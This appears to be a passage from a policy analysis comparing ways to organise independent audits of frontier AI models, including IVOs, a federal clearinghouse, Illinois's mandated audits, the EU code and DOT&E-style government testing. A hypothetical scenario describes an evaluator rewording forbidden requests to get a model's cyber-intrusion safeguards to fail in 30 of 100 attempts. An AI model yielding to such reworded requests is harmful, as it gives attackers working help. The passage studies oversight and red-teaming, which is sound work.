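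Fathom, a group that promotes the IVO model, sponsored the California bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom also welcomed Connecticut's pilot, which it calls voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Fathom survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Few respondents had probably heard of IVOs before, so their answers may have depended heavily on how Fathom described them.

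Under a licensing system, developers could still choose and pay their evaluators. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed to keep the regulator's approval, and many still reported false readings. Licensing is more effective if the government rechecks some of the evaluators' work and is willing to withdraw licences. But if only three or four firms qualify, officials might hesitate to withdraw a licence because developers could then be unable to get the assessments the law requires.

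The Foundation for American Innovation sees an advantage in relying on private specialists, who have more capacity than the government and a competitive incentive to do well. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat, unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

### A clearinghouse that picks the evaluator

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that chose to join would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to support accredited firms, including new ones. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor, so the developer could not reward a lenient firm with more work.

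The evidence from Gujarat is for a package that included back-checks, so the case for a clearinghouse would be stronger if it also paid a second firm to repeat part of each audit. The clearinghouse would also need a rule on publication, because a developer can withhold a report even when it did not choose the auditor.

The idea has some support among people who study AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Kalkar and colleagues discuss ways to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them.

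However, the clearinghouse's fee system would be voluntary, whereas Gujarat's plants were required to have audits. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out and hire its own auditor, or none. The government could discourage this by buying AI only from members, much as many buyers of face recognition software insist on a NIST test. That would have less effect on a developer that earns most of its money from private customers.

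The clearinghouse would also be exposed to politics, since its officials could refuse accreditation to firms they disliked. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because of *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. But a federal clearinghouse would be subject to the same rulings.

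Officials might have a pretext for excluding some evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangerous AI. Such ties could bias an evaluator towards finding danger, so a clearinghouse would have reason to ask about them, but it would also have to ask about ties to AI companies. Published criteria and a random draw among the accredited firms would make it easier to see whether officials were treating the two kinds of ties differently.

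Choosing an evaluator at random works only if enough firms are eligible. Suppose eight firms are accredited, but three have recently worked for the developer, two others have no biology specialists and another two are busy. That leaves one firm, so the developer can predict which will be chosen.

### Audits that companies commission

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for audits that developers commission themselves. An auditor would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. The company could correct factual errors in the draft report. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

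Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the plan grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly describes a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risk across the company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
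- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had seriously deceived it.

These grades would make it harder for a company to oversell a limited audit. A clean AAL-1 report, for example, would be weak evidence against deliberate concealment, because the auditor would have taken much of its information from the company.

The plan has several protections against capture. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. An "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government would approve, could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. This body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created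 in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. When a developer offers poor terms, an evaluator can cite the standard, which is easier than negotiating every clause alone. But the standard is voluntary, so it does little to constrain a developer that can find a less demanding evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues observe that people largely agree on the conditions evaluators need but have said little about which institutions would ensure them.

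Illinois has gone further than any other state by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

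The auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any significant deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

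Illinois audits check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety plan. The law does not require auditors to judge whether the plan is good enough, a judgment an IVO would make under the FRONTIER Act. This may help explain why AI companies backed the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

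The EU's code focuses on testing the model. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if a comparable model has already proved acceptably safe and the new one is no riskier. They can also skip it if they search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, though they must then account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow.

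Critics doubt that auditors can be independent of their clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House's agreement with AI companies and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from an accreditation requirement. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators will provide meaningful oversight.

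Brundage and colleagues can answer that companies already pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. The comparison only partly supports them, because financial auditors have long-established rules and can check a company's claims against bank records, while AI auditors have nothing as reliable to check against. Many of Brundage's co-authors also work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became normal. The paper's strongest practical argument is that companies and auditors can start quickly, without waiting for a legislature.

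### One bad finding in four systems

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model shortly before release. The developer has said its safeguards stop people from using the model to break into computer networks, but the evaluator rewords some forbidden requests and gets working help in 30 of 100 attempts. The evaluator wants the developer to fix the safeguards before release. The developer replies that real attackers would not behave this way, and it wants to keep its launch date.

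With a government office like DOT&E, the developer could neither refuse the test nor edit the report. Pressure would more likely come from the office's superiors. A director who feared dismissal might leave rewording out of the test plan, or describe the 30 successes as a minor concern. Officials would have trouble suppressing a signed report, because the committees in Congress would get the same text as the secretary. Officials could still classify it and keep it from the public. The launch could also go ahead before the report was finished unless the law made the developer wait for it, as the Pentagon must before starting full-rate production of a weapon.

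The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO assessment at least every six months, so a developer could release a model soon after one assessment and use it for months before an IVO had a chance to find the fault. An IVO that did find it might soften its report to keep the client. Even if the IVO reported the fault plainly, the Commerce Department could step in only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, which a 30% failure rate may not prove. California doesn't require developers to hire an IVO at all.

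An auditor assigned by a clearinghouse would have less reason to soften its report, since the developer did not hire it and could not promise it more work. The developer could still challenge the assignment, for example by alleging that the auditor had a conflict of interest. If the rules allowed, the developer could also leave the clearinghouse before the audit was complete. A voluntary clearinghouse would therefore need to require members to stay until any audit under way had been published.

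In Illinois, the finding would matter most if it showed that the developer had broken the law or its own plan. If the plan promised to block rewritten requests, the auditor could report a clear deviation. A developer can protect itself from such a report by writing a vague plan that promises only "appropriate testing."

The Illinois developer also controls the published copy. It could remove the exact wording of the requests to protect cybersecurity, and it probably should. Removing the auditor's conclusion would be harder to justify, because the developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But even the state's attorney general gets a redacted report, so an official who suspected an improper redaction might have to go to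 court to see the missing text.

The clearinghouse best protects the evaluator while the report is being written, and DOT&E's rules do so once it is finished. A legislature could combine them by having a clearinghouse assign the evaluator and requiring the evaluator to send lawmakers the same report it sends the developer. Lawmakers would still have to decide who can delay the launch.

### Too few evaluators, weak measures and secrecy

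All four designs would draw on the same small group of specialists. METR, for example, is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and advising the EU's AI Office. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the Illinois law leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise it requires. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the group further, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues warn that the profession has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. A government that makes audits compulsory too soon may get routine paperwork from firms that do not understand the models.

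Even a skilled and independent evaluator may be unable to measure what a law requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science. Weak measures also make capture harder to detect, because when honest experts could reasonably disagree about a danger, a biased one can choose the convenient answer without saying anything demonstrably false.

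Results also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with software monitoring for changes between audits. An annual audit like the one in Illinois can provide useful information about a company's habits, but it may miss many new models.

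Secrecy limits all four designs because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Governments can also keep the testing rules secret. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports on a lawsuit over the government's unpublished testing framework. A government can, without helping attackers, publish who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator was allowed to see and who could change its report.
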